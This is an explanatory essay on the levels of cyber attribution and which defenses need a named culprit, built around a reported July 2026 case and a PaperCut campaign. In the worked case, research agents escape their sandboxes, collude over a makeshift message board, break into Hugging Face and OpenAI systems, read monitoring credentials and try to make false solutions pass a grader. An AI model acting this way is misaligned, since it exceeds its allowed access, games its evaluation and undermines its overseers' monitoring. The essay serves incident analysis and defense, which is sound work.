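# Which defenses against a suspected rogue AI require knowing the culprit

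## What attribution means, and the levels at which it can be known

In computer security, attribution means working out who or what is behind an attack. Investigators developed it to identify people, mostly criminals and spies, but suspects can now also be AI systems. These include agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools that let them act on computers, such as by reading files, logging in to services and running programs. A suspected rogue AI is an AI system that appears to be acting harmfully outside its operators' control, but nobody has yet confirmed this.

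Suppose a company's security staff find that something is copying passwords from one of their servers and using them to log in to others. The commands arrive too fast for a person to be typing them, so the staff suspect AI agents, but they do not know which model is involved, whose it is, or whether anybody meant this to happen. They can still cut the server off from the network, fix the flaw that let the intruder in and cancel the stolen passwords. Until they can name a culprit, though, they cannot collect damages, give the police a suspect or ask a government for sanctions. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was in roughly this position in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had closed the flaw, rebuilt machines and revoked credentials while it still did not know which model powered the attacker's agents.

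### The traces an investigation starts from

Most investigations begin with technical indicators, which are observable traces of an attack. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) uses a common classification with three types. Atomic indicators are single facts that lose their value if broken down further, such as an internet address, an email address or a domain name. Computed indicators are the results of calculations. The usual example is a hash, a short signature derived from a file. It stays the same as long as the file does, so a defender can use it to recognize a known malicious program. Behavioral indicators are combinations of actions, such as a series of deceptive emails to junior employees followed by unauthorized remote connections that deliver a particular piece of malware. A network administrator can scan for all of these without knowing who left them, although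 a behavioral pattern sometimes points to a group that has worked the same way before.

A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that proves identity to a computer system. Anyone with a copy can use it, so a login record shows which credential was used but not who used it.

Command-and-control is the channel through which an attacker sends instructions to compromised machines. Attackers often reuse the servers behind that channel across operations, so the servers can be useful evidence. Their value depends on how the attacker got them. As Rid and Buchanan point out, a rented server may lead to a provider's registration records, and one the attacker owns may lead to a physical location. A hijacked server leads, at least at first, to a bystander whose machine or account the attacker used without permission.

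### How, what, and who and why

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution comes in degrees, depends partly on the political stakes, and takes place on three levels. They were criticizing the habit of treating it as a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve.

At the technical level, also called tactical, attribution means knowing how an attack works and which machines, files, accounts or keys it uses. At the operational level, it means knowing the attack's overall architecture, the attacker's profile, and which campaign, system or operator the activity belongs to. At the strategic level, it means knowing which person, company or state is responsible, and why the attack happened.

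Investigators can have an answer at one level and none at the next. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared key modules with the malware Duqu. The code was not widely available, so researchers concluded with reasonable certainty that the same authors had written both. This linked the two operations, which is operational attribution, but did not identify who was behind them.

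Certainty tends to fall as the questions move from how an attack was carried out toward why. Analysts can establish how an intruder got in from log files and recovered code, but they can rarely find a motive there. To identify one, they have to form hypotheses and test them against other material, such as intercepted calls or knowledge of a region's politics. Intelligence agencies have far more of this material than private companies do. Investigations don't always start with technical evidence, though. An agency may hear of a planned attack from an informant before any technical trace exists, and then look for traces.

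### Lin's version: machine, intruder, responsible party

Herbert Lin's Hoover Institution essay, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, divides the subject differently, starting from an invented case. Tony administers a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco, and someone takes control of it remotely. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas belonging to Karen, who knows nothing about the intrusion. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, has broken into Karen's computer and is working through it from a keyboard in Greece. The head of the group is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, the officer had complained to him over dinner about activity at the San Francisco facility.

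Lin says the question "who did it?" can be answered by naming a machine (Karen's, or George's if the trail reaches that far), a human intruder (George), or the party ultimately responsible. He thinks one could make a plausible case that the responsible party is Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and no amount of forensic work would settle which, because the answer depends on law and policy about what makes a state responsible.

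The two schemes partly overlap. Rid and Buchanan sort the questions an investigator asks, while Lin sorts the things an investigator might identify. Identifying Lin's machine is technical attribution, and identifying his responsible party is strategic attribution. Identifying his intruder can be operational or strategic. An online alias that ties several break-ins together is an operational finding, while the legal name of a person police could arrest is a strategic one. Lin also has no separate category for grouping incidents into campaigns, which makes up much of Rid and Buchanan's operational level.

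The alias and the name deserve separate treatment, as a 2013 report by the security firm Mandiant on a hacking group it called APT1 shows. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, find all of Lin's answers in the report: the addresses of command-and-control servers, a persona called "ugly gorilla" that Mandiant linked to a man named Wang Dong, and a unit of China's army. Lin notes that Mandiant was confident about the personas and highly confident about the army unit, but much less confident about the real names. So investigators can be surer of the organization than of the individual, and they don't always establish the levels in order.

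### Five things to know about an AI attacker

Both schemes assume a human perpetrator, though Lin mentions in passing that the perpetrator could be a program someone had set to run autonomously, and the abstract of the journal version of his essay, also titled *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, describes the perpetrator as only "often" a human being. With an AI agent, George's role divides into several parts, and a defender may know some of them but not others. Most of these parts come from *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). Five matter here: the machine or workload, the model, the account, the operator who can switch the agent off, and the party answerable for it.

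A workload is a particular job running on rented or owned computers. An agent's prompts, tools and control loop often run on computers the operator chooses, while its model runs in a vendor's data center and replies over the internet. The victim sees traffic from the tools but not the model itself. The traffic may also pass through a bystander's machine, as George's did.

A vendor may host the model, in which case the vendor can stop serving an attacker. The model may instead be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its files, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Knowing the model does not identify the user, because a popular model has many users.

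The account connects the two. A vendor records each call to a hosted model against a customer account, and can suspend that account. But the vendor doesn't see what the agent does with the model's answers, and the victim doesn't see the calls, so neither can link the agent to an account from its own records. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. The customer account is different from the accounts an agent logs in to during an attack, which may belong to bystanders whose passwords have leaked. An operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no vendor account to find.

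The operator builds and deploys the agent, and can normally switch it off. Chocron and colleagues treat the operator and the account holder as the same party. They usually are, but not when someone runs an agent on a stolen key. An operator may also not know that its own agents are involved. OpenAI's agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI did not realize this until July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

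Who is answerable for the agent is a question of law and judgment as much as fact. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agent identity in China, warns that a "straw principal" can be a definite legal person without being the party actually responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) raises the more complicated case of agents that trigger one another's actions, where responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers.

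Investigators may know almost any combination of these. A vendor that notices an abusive session knows the model and the account but may not know whose systems the agent is attacking. A victim may have only an internet address. A company could admit that one of its agents did the damage before working out which model the agent was using.

Attribution can also cover why an incident happened, which is harder to establish when an AI is involved. Chocron and colleagues describe a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another firm's service, and a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending out private data. Neither operator wanted this, but a criminal could deploy an agent to do the same things on purpose, and the victim's logs might look much the same. Lin says attribution normally becomes a concern once investigators have decided that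 an incident involved foul play, but with an agent, that may be one of the last things they learn. Calling an AI "rogue" is a strategic finding because it depends on what the operator intended and could control. Findings of this kind usually take the longest to reach, so waiting for confirmation that an AI is rogue can delay a defender's response.

### What each response needs

According to Lin, the kind of attribution needed depends on the purpose. If Tony wants his files to stop disappearing, he needs to know that a computer in Arkansas is deleting them, and it doesn't matter that Karen, who owns it, is innocent. A prosecutor needs to identify George as the person who used the computer to delete the files. A government that wants to prevent the next attack needs to identify whoever hired George, because that party can hire someone else.

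Rid and Buchanan end on a stronger claim, that almost any response, whether by police, diplomats or armed forces, requires identifying the offender first. This is plausible for those three groups, but it leaves out what network administrators do, and some of the paper's own evidence counts against it. When the security firm Kaspersky published reports on two spying operations, Miniduke and Icefog, it named no suspect or suspected country, and the intruders retreated anyway. Publishing worked less well against a third operation, NetTraveler, which moved its command-and-control servers to Hong Kong and carried on. As Grindal and colleagues fairly point out, one can defend against an attack without attribution, but the attacker then has no reason not to try again.

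The table below extends Lin's idea to ten responses. "Least" means the minimum level of attribution that lets a response reach its proper target. How sure the responder should be and whether the law permits the response are separate questions. Each row is a claim tested in the later sections.

| Response | The least a responder must know | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic or isolate a machine | An address, account or pattern of behavior that carries the attack | Technical |
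| Patch | The flaw that the attack uses, or could use | Technical |
| Sinkhole (redirect an attacker's command traffic to a server that defenders run) | The domain names or addresses that compromised machines contact for instructions | Technical |
| Revoke credentials | Which passwords, keys, tokens or certificates the attacker holds or may hold | Technical |
| Shut down compute | Which workload is part of the attack, and who is able to stop it | Technical, and part of operational |
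| Counter-attack | Which machine is attacking, and whether it belongs to the attacker or a bystander | Operational |
| Sue for damages | A person or organization that is legally answerable for the harm | Strategic |
| Sanction | The person, company or state to penalize, and its link to the attack | Strategic |
| Prosecute | The person who set the attack in motion, and usually what they intended | Strategic |
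| Retaliate | The state or organization ultimately responsible | Strategic |

The table would be wrong if defenders regularly had to learn a culprit's name before they could block, patch, sinkhole or revoke, or if governments could usefully punish an attacker they had not identified. The rows on shutting down compute and counter-attacking are the most open to dispute, because both actions affect machines outside the defender's network. Striking back at the address in Tony's logs would damage Karen's computer and leave George free to use another. A cloud provider that wants to stop a hostile workload has an easier problem, since it knows which customer is renting the machine, but it still has to work out whether that customer launched the attack or is a victim like Karen.

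## A worked case: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face fought off the July 2026 intrusion a week before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. Comparing what the two companies did before and after that discovery shows which responses required knowing the culprit.

OpenAI had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which drove most of the attack, was a research model OpenAI never intended to release. The company ran both with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a program away from the open internet. Without being told to by anyone at OpenAI, agents running on these models got out of the sandboxes, entered Hugging Face through the software that processes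 user-uploaded datasets, and used credentials they found there to spread through its internal systems.

Containment means stopping an attacker from doing more harm inside the systems a defender controls. Hugging Face did this on July 13. Stopping at the source means halting the attacking system where it runs. Only OpenAI could do that in this case, because the models were running on its computers, and it began doing so on July 19.

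### The size of the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to the company's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The first was at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 UTC on July 13. On July 11 there were 7,677, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed.

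The attack has several possible start dates. OpenAI dates the agents' first access to the internet to July 8. Hugging Face's record begins on July 9, when the agents were still working through outside machines, and they did not get anything out of Hugging Face's own servers until July 11. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the part inside its infrastructure about two and a half. The two companies also disagree about when the agents first ran commands on one of the outside machines. Hugging Face says they were doing so by 04:01 UTC on July 9, while OpenAI puts the first command at 08:30. The difference may only reflect which logs each company holds.

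By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or a related benchmark called CyberGym.

The number of agents comes from a separate investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators delegated much of the reading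 of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", so these figures are estimates.

Hugging Face contained the attack without OpenAI's records, which showed how many agents were involved. Its timeline, published two weeks after the attack, still refers to "the agent" in the singular.

### What Hugging Face did without a name

Hugging Face was slow to notice the attack, which fell mostly on a weekend. According to noze, several of its security tools had produced warnings, but the company's systems ranked them too low, so nobody put them together while the attack was building. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, writes in an article for SANS, a security training organization, that each of the agents' early probes was too minor to trigger an escalation by itself. Hugging Face eventually caught the intrusion with a system that uses a language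 model to sort through security alerts. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's security team cut off the attacker's network access on July 13. By July 16, when the company published its disclosure, it had also closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials so that the old ones stopped working, and tightened the rules on what could run on its clusters. These steps required only technical attribution, which meant knowing which code had let the intruder in, which machines the intruder had reached and which credentials it had taken.

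Technical attribution was laborious, though. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they could decode it. The logs also held far too many events to read by hand. The team first tried hosted AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face says this let the team do in hours what would usually take days.

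The responders replaced what they could not identify. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code across the servers, and the team could not tell these from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. According to Lee, the team rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. They also started replacing secrets without specific evidence that the attacker had taken them. Both measures took effort, but they let the company act before it had finished the technical investigation or identified a culprit.

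Hugging Face also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Neither step required a suspect, since a victim can report a crime by an unknown person.

In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face concluded that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, apparently built on a tool for security research. It suggested that the agents ran on either a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model that had none. Both guesses were wrong. The agents ran on their developer's own models, and the developer had reduced the safeguards. The error did no harm because none of the repairs depended on which model the agents used.

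The attack had already lost much of its force when Hugging Face cut it off on July 13, so these repairs deserve only part of the credit. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified, and they could not find out why. The number of actions in Hugging Face's record fell by about half that day, to 3,892. Hugging Face stopped what remained without knowing who was responsible, but we don't know whether the same measures would have stopped several hundred agents at full strength.

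### How the two investigations met

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, OpenAI responded as a customer that might have been affected. It asked Hugging Face on July 17 whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

That date comes from OpenAI's technical report, but other accounts give different dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the first contact on July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people told Reuters that the companies did not communicate about the hack until around July 20 (*OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, CTech). An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them. The likeliest explanation that fits all three accounts seems to be that the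 first contact was a routine customer inquiry and the companies only began discussing OpenAI's own role on July 20.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. A monitoring tool had picked up unusual requests involving credentials for Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's sandboxes. The agents had been using the server as their message board. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

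OpenAI's responders learned of the connection while trying to help Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted the company so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them because its own investigators had found that the intruder had taken them. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account.

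The three matches differ in strength. Two unrelated intruders can hold the same stolen credential. OpenAI judged from the matching credentials that it was "possible" both companies were investigating one incident, which seems about right. The outside account has a similar weakness, because its password had leaked publicly before the agents found it, so someone else could have been using it too. The hostname is stronger evidence because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research. It is very unlikely that all three matched by coincidence.

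This was operational attribution, and neither company could have made it from its own records alone. Hugging Face had the indicators but did not know whose agents had left them, while OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not that they were the intruders Hugging Face had described. The companies had already been in touch on July 17, but OpenAI then had no findings of its own to compare with Hugging Face's.

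OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that the two companies' first accounts described "materially different" attack paths. OpenAI emphasized the escape from its test environment and the use of stolen credentials, while Hugging Face began with the malicious dataset that reached its servers. The later reports fit both into one sequence, so the accounts probably differed because each company started with the part it could see.

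### What OpenAI stopped, and when

At 17:37 UTC on July 19, before OpenAI had made the link to Hugging Face, its responders started stopping the active ExploitGym runs because agents in them were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The responders had to know which workload was causing the trouble and have the authority to end it, but they did not have to know who else it had attacked.

The shutdown then widened over ten days, as OpenAI's report records:

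| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| July 19 | The ExploitGym runs then in progress (from 17:37 UTC) |
| July 20 | All further use of ExploitGym, and at first all outbound network access from the research sandboxes |
| By July 23 | All workloads using the research model's family, whose weights (the files that make up a trained model) it also locked away |
| July 25 | All training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
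| July 29 | One more version of a model from the same family, which it had only now identified |

Hugging Face could not have taken any of these steps, and neither could the police without first identifying OpenAI. As the last row shows, a shutdown may well be incomplete. OpenAI owned the models and the computers and had help from outside security experts, but it still found a leftover version ten days after starting.

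OpenAI also did some cleanup that looks more like Hugging Face's work. In the first hours of July 20, its responders deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI was both the operator and a victim, so it had to contain the intrusion and stop the agents at the source at the same time.

Once OpenAI knew what its agents had done, it could also warn the owners of outside accounts the agents had used. It became a possible target for legal action, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it by late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

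Investigators could now also ask why the agents had attacked. Hugging Face inferred from their actions that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted a way to make a false solution pass. Both explanations involve cheating on a test, but the second relies on evidence that only OpenAI had, and the investigators published it more than six weeks after Hugging Face had cut off the attack.

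### The six days in between

Between July 13 and July 19, Hugging Face had shut the intruder out but the agents were still running. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents spent this period attacking OpenAI's internal networks again and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. At 14:43 UTC on July 19, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This was more than two and a half hours after the first alert and almost three hours before OpenAI began stopping the runs.

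Nothing Hugging Face did to its own servers could have prevented this. It was partly luck that the agents' main target in those six days was the company that ran them rather than another outside company.

Earlier in the month, OpenAI had itself tried containment without stopping the source. On July 4, heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory, and the staff who investigated found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and had a rebuilt version running by July 6. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet by another route at 00:06 UTC on July 8. The repair had blocked the flaw OpenAI knew about, but the company had resumed running persistent agents on tasks that many of them could not solve, and they found a different flaw.

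A company that stops an agent at the source still has to do the kind of cleanup Hugging Face did, because an attack can outlast the workload that began it. On July 19, a different internal model, in a separate test, found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to create a new administrator credential. If OpenAI had ended only the original runs, the leftover keys would still have worked for anyone who found them.

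Knowing the culprit sooner would probably have helped Hugging Face, if OpenAI had acted on the information. A call on July 11 could in principle have ended the attack two days earlier. OpenAI also estimates that the system it now uses to monitor its agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate comes from rerunning the evidence afterward, and it assumes that someone would have responded to the alert by stopping the agents.

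An earlier alert gives reason to doubt that assumption. On June 27, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. The responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network. They knew which workload was responsible and that their own company was running it, and they could have ended the run, but the on-call staff advised that this was not required. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

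## Blocking traffic, isolating machines and patching flaws

Blocking traffic, isolating machines and patching flaws each require different evidence. To block traffic, a defender needs an indicator in the traffic, such as its source address. To isolate a machine, the defender needs to know that an intruder controls it. To patch a flaw, the defender needs to know only what the flaw is, and the patch works against every attacker who would have exploited the flaw.

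A campaign in the late summer of 2026 tested all three defenses against AI agents. PaperCut, whose software schools and offices use to manage printing, published a security advisory on August 27. Four days later, someone set hundreds of agents to exploit the flaws, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By September 2, the agents had broken into at least 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers to record attacks, published the fullest account, *AI-Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF*. It describes the operator as likely Russian-speaking but doesn't name them, and none of the defenses below required knowing who the operator was.

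### How long a block lasts

A firewall drops any connection that matches a rule on its list. Security software on individual machines can block files in the same way by matching their hashes. Defenders write some of these rules from their own logs and import others. GreyNoise published addresses, hashes and commands from the PaperCut campaign, so organizations that the agents had not yet reached could block these in advance.

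How long a block lasts depends on what it matches. In 2013 the security researcher David Bianco introduced the "pyramid of pain", which ranks indicators by how much trouble an attacker has when a defender blocks them. Cisco's *The Canadian Bacon* (2020) describes changing a hash, at the bottom, as trivial and getting around controls on methods, at the top, as very tough. The table below lists the pyramid's six layers from bottom to top, with examples from the PaperCut campaign.

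| Indicator | Example | How an attacker gets around a block |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The hash of a program that reads secrets stored by Windows | Recompile the program |
| Address | The two servers that ran the campaign | Rent another server |
| Domain name | None in GreyNoise's list | Register another name |
| Trace on a network or machine | A new account called "Administrator17" | Change the name in a script |
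| Tool | Ligolo, which tunnels traffic into and out of the victim's network | Find or write a replacement |
| Method | Asking the organization's login server for a copy of all its password data | Find another way to get the passwords |

A block on a hash may last only minutes, because changing one byte of a file gives it a new hash. A block on a method can last months if the attackers are people who have to learn a different way of working. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) therefore encourages defenders to focus on methods. But methods are harder to identify and apply than hashes and addresses, which are easy to collect and load into security tools, as Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* explains.

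The pyramid ranks indicators by how easily an attacker could change them, but attackers don't always change the easy ones. GreyNoise had been tracking the PaperCut campaign's main address since early July because of attacks on other companies' products, and the attacker was still using it at the end of August. Blocking it would have stopped a victim's server from downloading at least two of the attacker's tools, but might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents launched the main wave through a second server.

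Agents make it easier to change anything that exists only as software. GreyNoise warns that its list is incomplete because the attacker kept making changes during the attack. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes recovered files that include code for classifying failures and retrying. Blocking a hash or a file name may stop such an attacker only until the agent notices a failure.

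Methods seem to hold up better. An agent stealing Windows passwords still has to go where Windows stores them. The PaperCut agents used well-known techniques, and a web application firewall, which inspects web requests for signs of an attack, defeated them at least once. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion used familiar techniques, although its speed and autonomy were new. However, GreyNoise saw three different routes from a PaperCut server to control of the whole network, and an agent can try another route as soon as one fails. Agents that regularly invented new methods would weaken the top of the pyramid as well.

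Blocking addresses can also cut off innocent users. In May 2025 GreyNoise recorded 251 addresses probing for 75 known weaknesses in a single day, according to a summary of GreyNoise's *Coordinated Cloud-Based Scanning Operation Targets 75 Known Exposure Points in One Day*. All 251 belonged to Amazon's cloud, which rents addresses to one customer after another. Blocking them permanently would eventually shut out later customers, and blocking Amazon's whole range would cut off many legitimate services. Homes and offices often share addresses too. Defenders can limit the damage by letting blocks expire, or by blocking only the traffic from those addresses that behaves like the attack.

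### Isolating a machine

Isolation cuts a machine off from the network, usually while leaving it running so that investigators can examine it. An administrator can unplug a cable, disable a network port or use security software to block every connection except the investigators'. Isolation works no matter how the intruder got in, even if nobody has seen the method before, but only on compromised machines that the defender has found.

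In August 1992, intruders got into some of Texas A&M University's 12,000 Unix computers. The staff reasoned that even one insecure machine could serve as a base for further attacks, so they assumed every machine was compromised until shown otherwise. They blocked several important kinds of incoming traffic for the whole campus and restored them one machine at a time (Bejtlich, 2014, *Strategy, Not Speed*). This meant they didn't need a complete list of compromised machines, but users of clean machines lost those services too.

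Agents leave defenders less time to work out which machines to isolate. The PaperCut agents took between five and 144 minutes to gain full administrator control at each of 12 organizations. Isolating the print server three hours after the agents started on it would have been too late at all 12. Software can isolate a machine within seconds of an alert, but then false alarms also take machines offline.

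Isolating a machine can do more harm than the intruder. Some victims ran PaperCut on their domain controller, the server that handles logins for the whole organization. Isolating that server would stop the agents using it but could also lock out the staff. In a hospital, this might endanger patients before the intruder did. A security team can isolate an ordinary office computer on fairly weak evidence, but it needs either much better evidence or a working replacement before isolating a server like this.

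### Patching and the race to exploit

To patch a flaw, a vendor changes its code and publishes a new version, which each user then has to install. Neither the vendor nor the users need to know who is attacking. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that in early 2026 one group began exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined in by the seventh day. One patch stopped all six from using the flaw. Blocking them by address would have taken at least one rule for each group, and more whenever a group changed address.

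Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. The PaperCut agents downloaded the advisory and the versions of the software from before and after the fix, compared the versions and built exploits from the differences. They took just under four hours to go from an empty workspace to running commands on a real victim's server. Customers who had installed the patch in the four days after the advisory should have been safe.

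Most organizations patch far more slowly than that. Verizon's latest annual study found that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The organizations it studied fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38%. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Moody's, the credit-rating company, found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for others, based on data from February 2026. The two studies used different samples and may have started the clock at different points, but both found patching far too slow to stop an attacker who needs four hours.

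Attackers now exploit flaws sooner. The average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch existed. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could lower this average a lot, so it doesn't show that patching is usually too late. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the government catalog fell from 8.5 days to five. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the increase mainly to faster attacks on flaws that vendors had already disclosed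 and patched, where installing the patch quickly would have helped.

Sometimes no patch exists yet. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found an unpublished flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Open-source projects often discuss flaws privately while they prepare a fix, which becomes risky if a rumor is enough for an attacker to find the flaw. Until the patch arrives, defenders have to block traffic, isolate machines or switch off the vulnerable feature.

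Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. After attacks on an earlier PaperCut flaw in 2023, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told organizations that had not patched immediately to assume they had been compromised and to search for signs of it. And a patch closes only one flaw, as OpenAI found after repairing Artifactory.

### Does a defender need to know the attacker?

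Richard Bejtlich, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who has worked for several security companies, thinks this kind of defense is incomplete. In *Real Security Is Threat-Centric* (2009), a post on his blog TaoSecurity, he imagines a town that responds to burglaries by making everyone install locks and alarms, and points out that in a real case the police identified and arrested the burglars. Doing the same online would require better attribution.

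Bejtlich also has a more practical objection to containment itself. He wrote in 2014 that the first sign of an intrusion is typically the "tip of the iceberg", and that a team that reacts too quickly may destroy its only means of learning how far the intruder has spread. The team then evicts the intruder from one foothold and misses the others. Texas A&M nearly made this mistake. Its staff at first thought the intruders were unskilled, but by watching their connections they discovered a second, much more capable group behind the "foot soldiers" they had noticed. The staff's first response had been too weak to deal with that group.

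Intruders also react differently to being discovered. Some leave, while others spread to new machines or fight to keep the ones they have, as Bejtlich notes in TaoSecurity's *Five Reasons Attribution Matters*. Russian hackers who broke into the US State Department in 2014 fought back as defenders tried to remove them. The National Security Agency was able to spy on the attackers' tools and tactics, which its deputy director described as fortunate in remarks quoted in Schneier's *Incident Response as "Hand-to-Hand Combat"*.

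The best reply comes from Robert M. Lee's *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks* (2016). Lee agrees that defenders should group intrusions into campaigns and study how each one operates, but thinks naming a country or organization usually harms day-to-day defense. An analyst who believes China is responsible may look for stolen trade secrets and overlook other things. An invented name such as "Sandworm" lets the analyst use what investigators know about a group's past behavior without making assumptions about a government. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* makes a similar case and adds that firm evidence about who is responsible typically arrives too late to help defend a network.

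Lee's reply seems right for most of what Bejtlich wants defenders to know. Operational attribution covers how many groups are inside, which machines they use and what they do when someone notices them. Texas A&M's staff answered these questions by watching network traffic, without having to name anyone. The State Department case fits less well, because the NSA presumably had to know whose systems to spy on before it could see the tools. Even there, the useful information was about tools and tactics, and few victims have an intelligence agency to supply it.

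With agents, knowing the operator can mislead defenders. The PaperCut operator gave its agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, left over from earlier campaigns. Someone who knew the operator usually avoided these countries might have told organizations in South Africa and Brazil, both on the list, not to worry. But GreyNoise counted nine compromised servers in South Africa and five in Brazil, and does not know why the agents ignored the list.

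Knowing who is behind an attack does help defenders decide what to investigate first. The security company Red Canary gives the example of a red team, a group that an organization hires to attack it as a test. Defenders do not want to spend time on a red team while a real intruder is on the network. Giving the red team lower priority only works if the test is under control, and OpenAI's responders let a test continue in June that was not under control.

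The advice to watch before acting has also become riskier to follow. In 2014 Bejtlich could argue that attackers still did their important work at human speed, so defenders had time to study them. An agent that can take over a network in five minutes leaves little time for study, although the PaperCut operator left many victims alone for days after the first break-in. Defenders who cannot wait can save copies of logs and disks before they evict the intruder, and then treat every machine the intruder might have reached as compromised, as Texas A&M did in 1992 and Hugging Face did with a third of its infrastructure. They will rebuild some clean machines, but they are less likely to miss a foothold.

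## Redirecting command traffic: sinkholes and malware kill switches

A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive the traffic that infected machines would otherwise send to an attacker's server. A firewall rule can block that traffic for one organization, but a sinkhole can redirect it for every victim at once, including people who don't know they are infected. To set one up, defenders have to know how the infected machines find the attacker's server and then get control of the address or name they contact, but they don't have to know who the attacker is.

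### How infected machines find their controller

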